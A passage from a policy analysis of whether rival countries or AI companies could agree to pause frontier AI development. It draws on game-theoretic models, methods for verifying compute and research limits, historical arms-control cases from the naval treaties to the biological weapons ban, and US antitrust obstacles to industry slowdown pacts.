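### How much depends on the assumptions

The payoffs are illustrative. Gan had no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and also chose the cost of monitoring. The model is therefore better evidence that the window shrinks than that any real agreement would last 18.9 months.

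The result depends heavily on the risk figures. In the main physical scenario, full-speed AI development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Two racing countries face an 80% chance, compared with 2.3% if they complete a 36-month pause. With those figures in Gan's game, restarting is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, but the deal then holds only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is less valuable and the deal lasts barely three days.

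A greater shared danger therefore makes a pause more valuable but can make the threat of retaliation less believable. The stag hunt models leave out this second effect because they don't account for whether a country would restart after catching its rival cheating.

Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt, no matter how good the monitoring is. Monitoring can make a pause stable once both countries expect it to hold, but they still need some reason to expect that.

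Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the model, however, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the final milestone first, because its research is much faster. A breakout by the follower is therefore worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. The leader could cheat as well, and Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrank as chips accumulated, the deal could end at month 12.4.

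The model has no false alarms either. A real monitoring system might report cheating when a country was keeping its promise, and the other side might restart the race in response.

### Counting chips and watching training runs

Whether anyone could make even one finding every 31 months depends on what there is to find. Chips are the easiest part of AI development to check because they are physical objects. Governments already use satellite images and spies to follow the construction of data centres and power supplies.

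In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) found that such methods reveal the broad shape of a country's investments but not what its chips are computing. They judged that countries could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including that developers could spread training across many small sites and that armies would use AI for secret work.

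An agreement could start with countries declaring all their large data centres, which inspectors would visit to count the chips. The more chips they account for, the fewer remain for a secret project. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 10,000 would be too few to match the largest data centres, but more than enough for many smaller experiments.

Some computing power may not appear in the count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers specialised AI chips but leaves consumer graphics cards to further research. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful of these cards are nearly as capable as AI chips.

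Inspectors would also need to know whether the declared chips were serving customers with an existing model or training a better one. Researchers are working on several ways to tell these activities apart:

- **Electricity.** Training and serving customers draw power in different patterns, which a meter outside the chip can record. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested this idea on simulated data because its authors lacked real data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from a real Nvidia chip, the H200.
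- **Network traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints.
- **Mathematical proof.** A computer can produce a proof that it ran a particular program correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured the cost of such proofs for running models, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, and lists seven problems that researchers must solve before the method is practical.

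None of these methods is ready to support a treaty. A method that works on one chip may fail in a data centre whose operator is trying to disguise a training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) likewise concluded that the technology needed significant progress before states could verify compliance with confidence.

### Watching the research itself

A pause that limited only large training runs would leave companies free to discover better methods, which could make a later breakout much faster. Restrictions on research would close this gap but are harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), written for MIRI, examines 28 possible measures.

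The main difficulty is that research can require little equipment. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. The 10,000 missing chips in the example above could form 1,250 such groups.

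However, many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need bigger tests. A secret team that found a promising method would also need a lot of computing power to exploit it. If inspectors reviewed the code for every training run in the declared data centres, they could look for undeclared methods. The team could then use its discovery only in a secret data centre, which would have to be so large that it would be hard to hide.

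The measures that governments could introduce soonest rely on people. Scher lists protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, ordinary intelligence work, and statements that several employees of a company would have to sign. An American programme for reporting financial fraud offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer whistleblowers similar rewards and asylum for their families.

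In Gan's example, monitoring people could be enough to deter cheating. If a secret project employed 100 people, and each had a 1% chance per year of exposing it with convincing evidence, there would be about one finding a year, or 0.083 a month. That is more than deterrence requires, even at month 24. But if AI systems did most of the work and the project needed only ten people, the rate would fall to 0.008 a month, only a quarter of what deterrence requires at the start of the pause.

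Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts, so Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. Governments might be able to monitor these systems more closely than human researchers, since people would object less, but only if the systems ran on chips the governments knew about.

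Companies already have tools that inspectors could adapt to look for banned research at declared laboratories. AI systems review code for errors, and developers scan conversations with their models for forbidden uses. Inspectors would also have to make sure that a company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Scher warns that governments could misuse powers like these to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

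### When inspection reveals too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring consumes. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the greater obstacle is what inspectors might learn. An agreement needs enough inspection to reassure one side that the other is complying, but inspection may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting side could exploit. If inspectors must see 60% of a country's sites to deter cheating, and the country becomes dangerously exposed once they have seen 40%, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

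Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet continued to obstruct inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam from assassination, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people planning a coup. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

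The difficulty of detecting cheating can decide which weapons a treaty covers. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. Checking those would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. Data centres are also easy to count, but the computing inside them is more like aircraft production in the 1930s, because military and civilian work are hard to tell apart from outside.

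In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They consider the budget for inspectors typically negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. If they are right, Gan's model may exaggerate the financial obstacle while omitting a more serious one, the harm to a country when inspections expose its secrets. Adding that harm to Gan's cost of monitoring would shorten the deal, and if it doubled the cost, no deal would hold.

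The trade-off is especially difficult for AI because rivals need the same secrets to catch up. An inspector who learned a company's training methods could pass them to rivals. In Gan's terms, this would increase diffusion and shorten the response window that the inspection was supposed to protect. Anthropic had a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence about automated research.

Less intrusive inspections can sometimes solve the problem, as they did for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Political change may also help. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can lead states that had expected deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

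### Checking computations without seeing them

Coe and Vaynman suggest giving the inspections to a third party that would report only whether a country was complying. Both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq's experience shows why they might not. Harack and colleagues propose giving much of this job to computers that both sides have examined. Their system would work in four steps:

1. Chips or network devices produce a short digital fingerprint of the code and data in each computation. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents.
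2. The country being checked sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together.
3. Software there confirms that the originals match the fingerprints and tests whether the computation broke the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the neutral data centre.

Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which can produce the fingerprints and keep the data private. But researchers don't yet know whether it could withstand an attack by a capable government. Neither side can fully inspect a finished chip without destroying it, so each might also suspect the manufacturer of hiding a back door.

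Network devices avoid part of this difficulty because they can use simpler chips that the two countries could make together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the AI chips in as little as several months, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much the network system would cost at full scale. Someone would also have to build the neutral data centre securely enough to hold both countries' most valuable secrets.

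Armies would also object to revealing where their data centres are, since an enemy could then attack them. Harack and colleagues suggest putting military chips in sealed containers. Inspectors would check each container and fit it with monitoring equipment, and the army could then move it to a secret location.

These methods could greatly reduce what a country has to reveal about the chips it declares, but they do not help find chips it has not declared. To find those, governments would still depend on spies, whistleblowers and records of chip sales.

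## What past arms races between states show

Arms races resemble an AI race more closely than wars do, because the rivals compete without destroying each other's means of competing. States have tried to limit several arms races by treaty, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons but secretly ran a programme to make them for about fifteen years afterward, and no foreign government could prove it. In 1987, however, it agreed to allow American inspectors at the gates of one of its missile factories. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War slowed down without any treaty.

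### How Germany gave way at sea

In 1898 Germany began building a battle fleet to make Britain treat it as an equal. Its navy secretary, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, planned two capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for every three British ones. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), he expected such a fleet to pressure Britain into concessions. From 1908 Germany planned to start building four capital ships a year. Britain raised taxes and built faster. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 modern capital ships in service or under construction, against Germany's 26.

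Britain also kept making its ships larger and more heavily armed, which raised the price of competing. In a chapter of Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson's *Arms Races in International Politics* (2016), the historian Matthew Seligmann describes how Germany ran short of money for its navy. A crisis over Morocco in 1911 drew the German government's attention to weaknesses in its army, and the army then got first claim on military spending. Germany cut its building from four new capital ships a year to two. Tirpitz hoped to speed up again in 1913, but the chancellor and the treasury would not pay for it.

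Germany dropped out of the naval race with Britain, at least for a time, because it had more urgent rivals on land. Better information about how many ships Britain could build was a smaller factor. Kurt Riezler, an adviser to the chancellor, wrote in 1914 that Britain would always be able to build twice as many ships. Tirpitz's office had the same figures, but it had spent years asking for more ships because it would otherwise have had to admit that its programme had failed.

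Germany also turned down a pause. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed a "naval holiday" three times in 1912 and 1913. In the first version, Britain would cancel five capital ships if Germany cancelled the three it planned for 1913, leaving Britain's lead two ships smaller than if both had built. Maurer (2014) attributes the refusal largely to politics. The Kaiser replied that such a holiday was possible only between allies, and Tirpitz feared that it would encourage the Germans who wanted a cheaper navy. The German government wanted a political understanding with Britain before it would discuss ships.

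Maurer thinks Churchill was sincere, but 1914-1918-online treats the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda. Churchill may have had both motives, since offering restraint helped his own party accept his large budgets. A government or company that offered to pause AI while it was ahead would probably face the same suspicion, even if its terms were generous.

Losing the naval race also made Tirpitz more willing to go to war. Seligmann shows that Tirpitz had argued for peace while he needed time to finish his fleet. By October 1913 he was telling an audience that a great nation would do better to fight, and perhaps go under, than to give up its future. In the conclusion to the same book, the historian David Stevenson notes that Tirpitz had little say in the decisions of July 1914. But the money Germany moved to its army went into an arms race on land, which did more than the naval race to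 bring on the war.

To end an AI race in this way, the United States would have to make competing more expensive than China could afford, and China would need a more urgent use for the money. China has no obvious equivalent of Germany's fear of France and Russia. Unlike battleships, AI also brings in revenue that helps pay for the next model.

### The Washington treaty and the race in cruisers

After the First World War the United States, Japan and Britain began a new naval race. By November 1921 the United States had started or ordered 15 capital ships, Japan 14 and Britain eight. In Mahnken and colleagues' book, the historian Joseph Maiolo explains why none of the three governments wanted to continue. Japan spent 31.6% of its national budget on its navy in 1921. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, expected a race to end in "bankruptcy or war". The United States could have outbuilt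 the other two, but President Harding wanted to cut taxes.

The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the naval powers to a conference in Washington. On the first day, he proposed that they all stop building capital ships immediately and scrap many existing ones, although his naval advisers objected. The resulting treaty fixed the ratio of capital ship tonnage at 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, and Japan 315,000. With a few exceptions, the five countries agreed not to start building new capital ships for ten years.

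Japan's naval planners had wanted 70% of American strength since 1907, and the treaty gave them 60%. American codebreakers, led by Herbert Yardley, were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegation. They learned that Japan would accept 60% if it had to, so Hughes had no reason to offer more. Knowing Japan's limit made the negotiations less likely to fail, but it also let the Americans get better terms, which is why governments try to keep such instructions secret.

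In return, Japan got limits on fortifications in the Pacific. The United States promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, Britain did the same for Hong Kong, and Japan for Taiwan and several smaller island groups. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. The limits mattered because a fleet far from a good base could not fight at full strength. If the United States could have used only half of its fleet in the western Pacific, it would have had 2.5 units of strength there on the treaty's scale, against Japan's 3.

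An unequal limit can leave the weaker side secure, so China might accept less computing power than the United States if other terms protected its nuclear deterrent.

Stevenson observes that all three governments knew the United States would win an unrestricted race. On the information view, a deal requires this kind of agreement about the odds. But the treaty also depended on President Harding preferring lower taxes to having the world's largest navy. An American president who similarly thought that leading in AI was not worth the expense could make a similar offer, but Trump has promised to win the AI race.

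The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers. Navies that could no longer build battleships ordered cruisers instead, many as large as the rules allowed. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade, while the United States preferred fewer and larger ones. The powers limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the London treaty of 1930.

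Developers could respond to limits on AI in a similar way. If an agreement restricted only the largest training runs, developers could spend more on improving models after training, or let those models work longer on each problem. The naval powers took eight years to close their gap, and AI negotiators would have to move much faster or write limits that cover likely substitutes from the start.

The Washington treaty ended because Japan withdrew, not because anyone discovered a secret fleet. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio as a mark of inferiority, and the London treaty made them angrier. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had supported the London treaty. Hamaguchi died the next year. Opponents of the limits gained influence in the navy, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving. The limits expired at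 the end of 1936.

Domestic politics helped make the treaty possible and later helped end it. A country that left openly was less dangerous than one that cheated, because the other powers could start building again at the same time. They also had years to respond, because battleships were slow to build. Japan began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever made, in November 1937 and put it into service only in December 1941, whereas an AI developer could move much faster.

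### From satellites to inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969. Ferguson observes that the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. He thinks China should negotiate sooner, because being behind in AI leaves it exposed to an American attack. But the Soviets were also behind and exposed in the 1950s, and they responded by building more missiles, so China may respond by speeding up its work on AI.

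In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against such missiles to two sites in each country, later reduced to one. With so few defences, neither side could attack and expect to escape retaliation.

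Satellites made these agreements possible because they let each side check the other's compliance without inspectors, whom the Soviets saw as spies. Missile silos were large and stayed in one place, and submarines took a long time to build in shipyards that satellites could photograph. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what the treaties limited.

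But a satellite could not see how many warheads a missile carried. The United States replaced single-warhead missiles in 550 silos with the new Minuteman III, which could carry three warheads. Those silos still counted as 550 launchers, but now held up to 1,650 warheads. The Soviets did the same. As with the cruisers, the competition shifted to what the agreement did not limit.

Missiles on trucks were even harder to count. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the mobile Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited former missile bases at short notice. For 13 years, Americans also monitored the gates of a factory in Votkinsk that made a long-range missile resembling the SS-20.

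The total ban made checking easier, because a single missile in the wrong place would be evidence of a violation. Compliance with the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 was harder to check, because each side could keep up to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. START therefore let inspectors look at individual missiles to check that they carried no more warheads than declared.

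Inspection became possible after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, but scholars disagree about why he accepted it. One explanation is American pressure. Stevenson notes that American missiles had become much more accurate and both sides thought the military advantage was shifting to the West. Gorbachev also wanted to remove the Pershing II missiles from Europe. But pressure alone had not produced a deal under his predecessors. When the Pershings began to arrive in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

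A second explanation is economic. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the Soviet economy could no longer support the contest and that Gorbachev had few attractive alternatives to retreat. Economic strain explains why he wanted to spend less, but a poor country can keep racing by making its people poorer. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons after a famine.

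The third explanation emphasises ideas. Gorbachev came to believe that neither country could be safe if the other felt threatened. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives much of the credit to scientists from both sides of the Cold War who worked together. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which showed that the government could tolerate foreign monitors.

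Gorbachev's change of position on American missile defence is good evidence that ideas matter. In October 1986 he refused to reduce missiles unless President Reagan limited his plan for defences in space. In February 1987 he dropped that condition for the INF Treaty, though neither the Soviet economy nor the military balance had changed much in those four months. Soviet scientists had been arguing that their country could overcome such defences cheaply, and Gorbachev seems to have decided that the plan was not worth blocking a deal over.

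Economic decline probably gave any Soviet leader a reason to negotiate, but who was in charge affected when the concessions came and how large they were. This fits the view that a new leader can make a settlement possible. However, nobody trying to end another race can plan for a leader like Gorbachev to come to power. Stevenson warns that future adversaries may be less willing than Gorbachev was to "concede gracefully".

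This history suggests that verifying an AI agreement would depend on politics as well as technology. Some of the inspections agreed in 1987 required little more than people at a gate, and governments could have used them decades earlier. But once Gorbachev was willing to accept inspections, negotiators could draw on years of work on how to verify compliance. It would be useful to start developing ways to monitor data centres now, even if neither Washington nor Beijing is ready to allow them.

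These agreements were public, unlike the American promise in 1962 to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and several lasted long after the leaders who signed them left office. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. In 2019 it left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START, a successor to the 1991 treaty, expired in February 2026.

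### A ban without inspections

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. President Nixon had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and his advisers saw little military use for germs, which other countries might learn to make cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

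The Soviets expanded their programme instead of ending it. Around 1974 they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that worked on weapons under the cover of civilian medical research. By the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

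This case most clearly supports the view that promises need enforcement. Distrust may have made the problem worse. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. Inspections might have helped by showing the Soviets that they were wrong about the American programme, as well as by exposing their own.

The Soviet programme also gives reason not to rely on whistleblowers. A secret AI project of 100 people would produce about one leak a year only if each member had a 1% chance per year of exposing it. Suppose that the Soviet programme employed an average of only 10,000 people over the 15 years before Pasechnik defected. It would then have had one decisive leak in 150,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret project of 100 people would last 1,500 years on average before someone exposed it.

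Soviet scientists could rarely travel, and many probably knew only part of what their programme was doing. An AI agreement could make whistleblowing more likely by rewarding whistleblowers and giving them somewhere to go. But secret AI work would also be most likely where speaking out was dangerous, so assuming a 1% chance of whistleblowing may be far too optimistic.

Governments negotiated from 1995 to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats but could expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biological defence programme, the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Biological research is difficult to police because the same laboratories can make vaccines or weapons. AI research has a similar problem, since a better training method can improve a permitted model or a forbidden one.

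### The cases side by side

| | Anglo-German race | Washington treaty | American-Soviet agreements | Biological weapons ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Capital ships | Capital ships and aircraft carriers | Silos, submarines and bombers; mobile missiles with inspections | Very few |
| Rivals | Two | Five | Two | Two main rivals, many signatories |
| Time to break out | Years | Years | Years for new missiles, less for extra warheads | Possibly months |
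| Value | Military | Military | Military | Disputed military value; related research is commercial |
| Cost pressure | Heavy on Germany | Heavy on Japan and Britain | Heavy on the Soviet Union | Light |
| Domestic change | Army took priority over navy | Helped the treaty in 1921, hurt it in the 1930s | Gorbachev took power | Nixon ended the American programme |
| How long limits lasted | No formal limits; slower building from 1912 to 1914 | 1922–36 | ABM 1972–2002; INF 1988–2019; START 1994–2009 | In force since 1975, but the Soviets broke it from the start |

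The limits worked best on weapons that were easy to count, such as battleships and missile silos, but these were also large and therefore expensive. The biological programme was easier to hide and cost much less. These cases therefore can't show whether governments kept to the limits because they feared discovery or because they were glad to save the money. Large data centres are like battleships in being both visible and expensive, while an AI experiment on a few chips is more like work in a biological laboratory.

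The number of rivals does not explain why some agreements held and others failed. Five countries kept to the main naval limits for more than a decade, while the ban on biological weapons failed between two countries. Having more parties probably makes agreement harder, but the five naval powers could see one another's ships, which made compliance easier to check.

### Whether AI is too different to compare

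A common objection to comparing AI with past arms races is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a battleship. Hospitals, banks and schools use the same models as armies, so a limit would affect far more than military power. Private companies also do most AI development, whereas Stevenson finds that most major arms innovations still came from government arsenals and laboratories even after large private arms makers emerged in the nineteenth century. In 1922 governments could stop building battleships by cancelling their own orders. AI companies have millions of customers besides governments, and under a limit they would lose income they have promised to investors.

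Stafford and Trager (2022), in the preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution*, identify another difference, which is that the benefit of each further advance may grow in an AI race instead of shrinking. Once two navies have a hundred ships each, one more ship adds little. A country that can destroy its enemy even after being attacked likewise has little military reason to build more warheads. But a more capable AI system might help build an even better one, which would leave racers with no obvious point at which they had enough.

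The usual reply is that governments could limit the equipment instead of the uses, because chips and large data centres, unlike ideas, can be counted. The supply of chips is also unusually concentrated. Ferguson notes that factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and China cannot make them in large numbers without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Battleships, by contrast, came from shipyards in at least five countries. Governments could also restrict the training of new models while keeping existing ones in use, so hospitals and banks would lose future improvements but keep the tools they already had.

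This reply only partly answers the objection, because counting chips could fail in the same way as counting missile launchers. Suppose an agreement limits each country to a million chips, but every year better methods double what each chip can do. After three years, those chips could do as much as eight million could when the agreement began. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly or restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to check.

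Commercial value can also help a deal, because it gives the leader something to share. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader shares some of its discoveries if the follower stays out of the most dangerous research. Payments would work less well, because the leader could stop them once it was too far ahead for the follower to catch up. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. But if the prize is large, the bargain works only when the gap between the two is moderate, because a follower that is far behind has little leverage and one that is close may prefer to race.

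Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and can get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that American protection of allies also helped keep the number low. The treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and China would hardly accept a similar arrangement for AI unless it were among the countries given that right.

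### Why four cases are not enough

Four cases can illustrate these arguments, but they can't show how often limits succeed. Three of the four produced treaties, which makes arms control look far more common than it is. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the American-Soviet nuclear contest with a nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France, in which the rivals never negotiated limits. Warships were just as easy to count then, so if that race had replaced the Washington treaty in the table, being able to count weapons would look much less important.

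Gan cites nuclear arms control, the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the Paris climate agreement to show that rivals can cooperate on terms they can verify. Because governments reached an agreement in all three cases, these examples show that cooperation is possible but not how likely it is. To judge that, we would also need to look at failed negotiations and at races in which nobody tried to negotiate.

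The cases are also connected, because later governments learned from earlier races. The governments that met in Washington in 1921 had just lived through a world war that many people blamed partly on an arms race. Gorbachev inherited satellites, treaties and experienced negotiators from the SALT years. AI negotiators could draw on all of this experience, but they might have to act before a disaster has made anyone willing to use it.

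## Whether rival companies can settle, from patent pools to the 2026 calls to slow down

Rival companies, unlike rival states, have a government above them that can enforce the terms for ending a contest. The US government did this for aircraft makers in 1917 and, without meaning to help them, for cigarette companies in 1971. In 2026, AI companies asked it to help them slow down.

### How the aircraft makers settled

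The Wright brothers patented their system for controlling an aeroplane in 1906, then sued competitors who used similar ones, above all Glenn Curtiss. A federal appeals court upheld the patent in 1914. By early 1917 its new owner, Wright-Martin, was demanding 5% of the price of every aircraft other companies sold, and at least $10,000 a year from each company. Curtiss's company also had patents and wanted royalties.

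The United States was about to enter the First World War with very few military aircraft. In March 1917 Congress set aside $1 million to acquire the basic aircraft patents, by compulsory purchase if necessary. A federal advisory committee proposed a compromise, and that July the aircraft manufacturers formed an association whose members could use one another's patents for $200 per aircraft. Wright-Martin received $135 of each fee, Curtiss $40 and the association $25.

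Wright-Martin's original demand of 5% would have come to $300 on a $6,000 aircraft, so it gave up more than half of what it had asked for. But it no longer had to sue to collect, and the government could have taken the patent anyway. The companies were also arguing about royalties, which are easy to divide.

The patent dispute may not have been much of a deadlock. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The Myth of the Early Aviation Patent Hold-Up*, argue that the patents had not stopped American companies from building aircraft, and that the government used its power as the main buyer to push royalties down. Even if they are right, the threat of compulsion got the companies to settle within months, after years in court.

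The pool ended the lawsuits, but its purpose was to build aircraft faster. It may later have slowed invention. In 1972 the Justice Department sued to break it up, arguing that companies had less reason to invest in research if they had to share the results, and the pool ended in 1975. People who want slower AI might welcome less investment in research, but sharing methods would also narrow the gap between AI companies, and in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model close rivals cut more corners on safety.

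### The ban on cigarette commercials

In the 1960s cigarette companies spent heavily on television, largely to take customers from one another. Suppose that two companies would each earn 50 if neither advertised. Advertising costs 15 and takes 20 from a rival that stays off the air, but takes nothing from a rival that also advertises:

- Neither advertises: 50 each
- Only A advertises: 50 + 20 − 15 = 55 for A, and 30 for B
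- Both advertise: 35 each

Each company does better to advertise whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if neither could.

From 1967 federal regulators also required broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials to give free time to anti-smoking messages. In July 1969 the cigarette companies told Congress that they would stop advertising on television and radio by September 1970 if it exempted them from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making such agreements. Congress instead banned the commercials from 2 January 1971. The ban took all the companies off the air, as they had offered, without requiring them to trust one another, and anyone with a television could check compliance.

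Federal Trade Commission (FTC) figures show that the companies' spending on advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971. By 1975 it had reached $491 million, roughly the 1970 level after inflation, because the companies had moved into magazines, newspapers, billboards and promotions. Navies had similarly turned to cruisers after the Washington treaty.

The companies seem to have profited from the ban. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that market shares became more stable and profit margins rose. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988), in *Finessing the Political System*, concluded from share prices that the ban had benefited the companies. Average cigarette consumption per adult rose slightly until 1973, perhaps because most anti-smoking messages disappeared along with the commercials.

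An AI slowdown could be profitable for similar reasons. Companies would spend less on training new models and could sell their existing ones for longer. The extra profit would encourage them to keep to the deal, but it would also give regulators reason to doubt that safety was the motive.

### Why a private pact is legally risky

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between American competitors that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price-fixing and many limits on output, without considering any benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A pact to delay new AI models could look like a limit on output.

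Customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses. If a court found that a pact had cost 10 million subscribers $10 each, the companies would owe $300 million. Executives can also go to prison for the most blatant violations.

Concern for public safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had stopped its members from competing on price, rejecting its argument that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme as cover for an agreement not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. Officials who remember that case may suspect that companies promising to cooperate on safety plan to do less safety work.

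A company can lawfully slow down alone, and competitors can lobby together for a law that slows them all. Conditional promises are legally riskier. Lawfare quotes a leading AI company as saying it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and everyone could verify it. Rivals in a stag hunt need this kind of assurance before they can stop. But if a competitor publicly accepted the offer and both slowed down, a court might treat the exchange as an agreement.

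### What an exemption would have to permit

An antitrust exemption for AI would have to specify which decisions companies could make together. They might need to agree on when to start training a model, how much computing power to use or how long to wait before release, but they would not need to discuss prices, wages or how to divide up customers. A government body could decide when a slowdown was justified and when it should end, so that the companies could not prolong it for profit. The exemption would also have to cover lawsuits by states and private customers, since a promise by federal officials not to sue would not prevent those.

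Lawfare suggests an existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information as a model. A similar exemption would suit the cooperation that Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, wanted to protect, including joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources. It would help less with a pause, because letting companies warn rivals about a danger does not also let them agree to stop work.

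For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust specialists how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance from the Justice Department or the FTC would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected that regulators are not competent to weigh lost competition against public safety, and that the 1978 ruling may forbid them to do so.

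Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, they can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. However, a favourable answer states only what the department currently intends and does not bind private plaintiffs.

An American antitrust exemption would not cover companies in Europe. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The closest it has offered since is a limited safe harbour for competitors who agree on sustainability standards.

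### Anthropic withdraws a promise

A company that slows down alone avoids the antitrust problem but risks losing its position. Anthropic accepted that risk in 2023, when it promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The revised policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

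If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's argument is correct, because a company that stops alone falls behind without stopping the race. But the reversal showed that the original promise was a weak commitment, because Anthropic could rewrite its own policy and nobody outside the company could penalize it for doing so.

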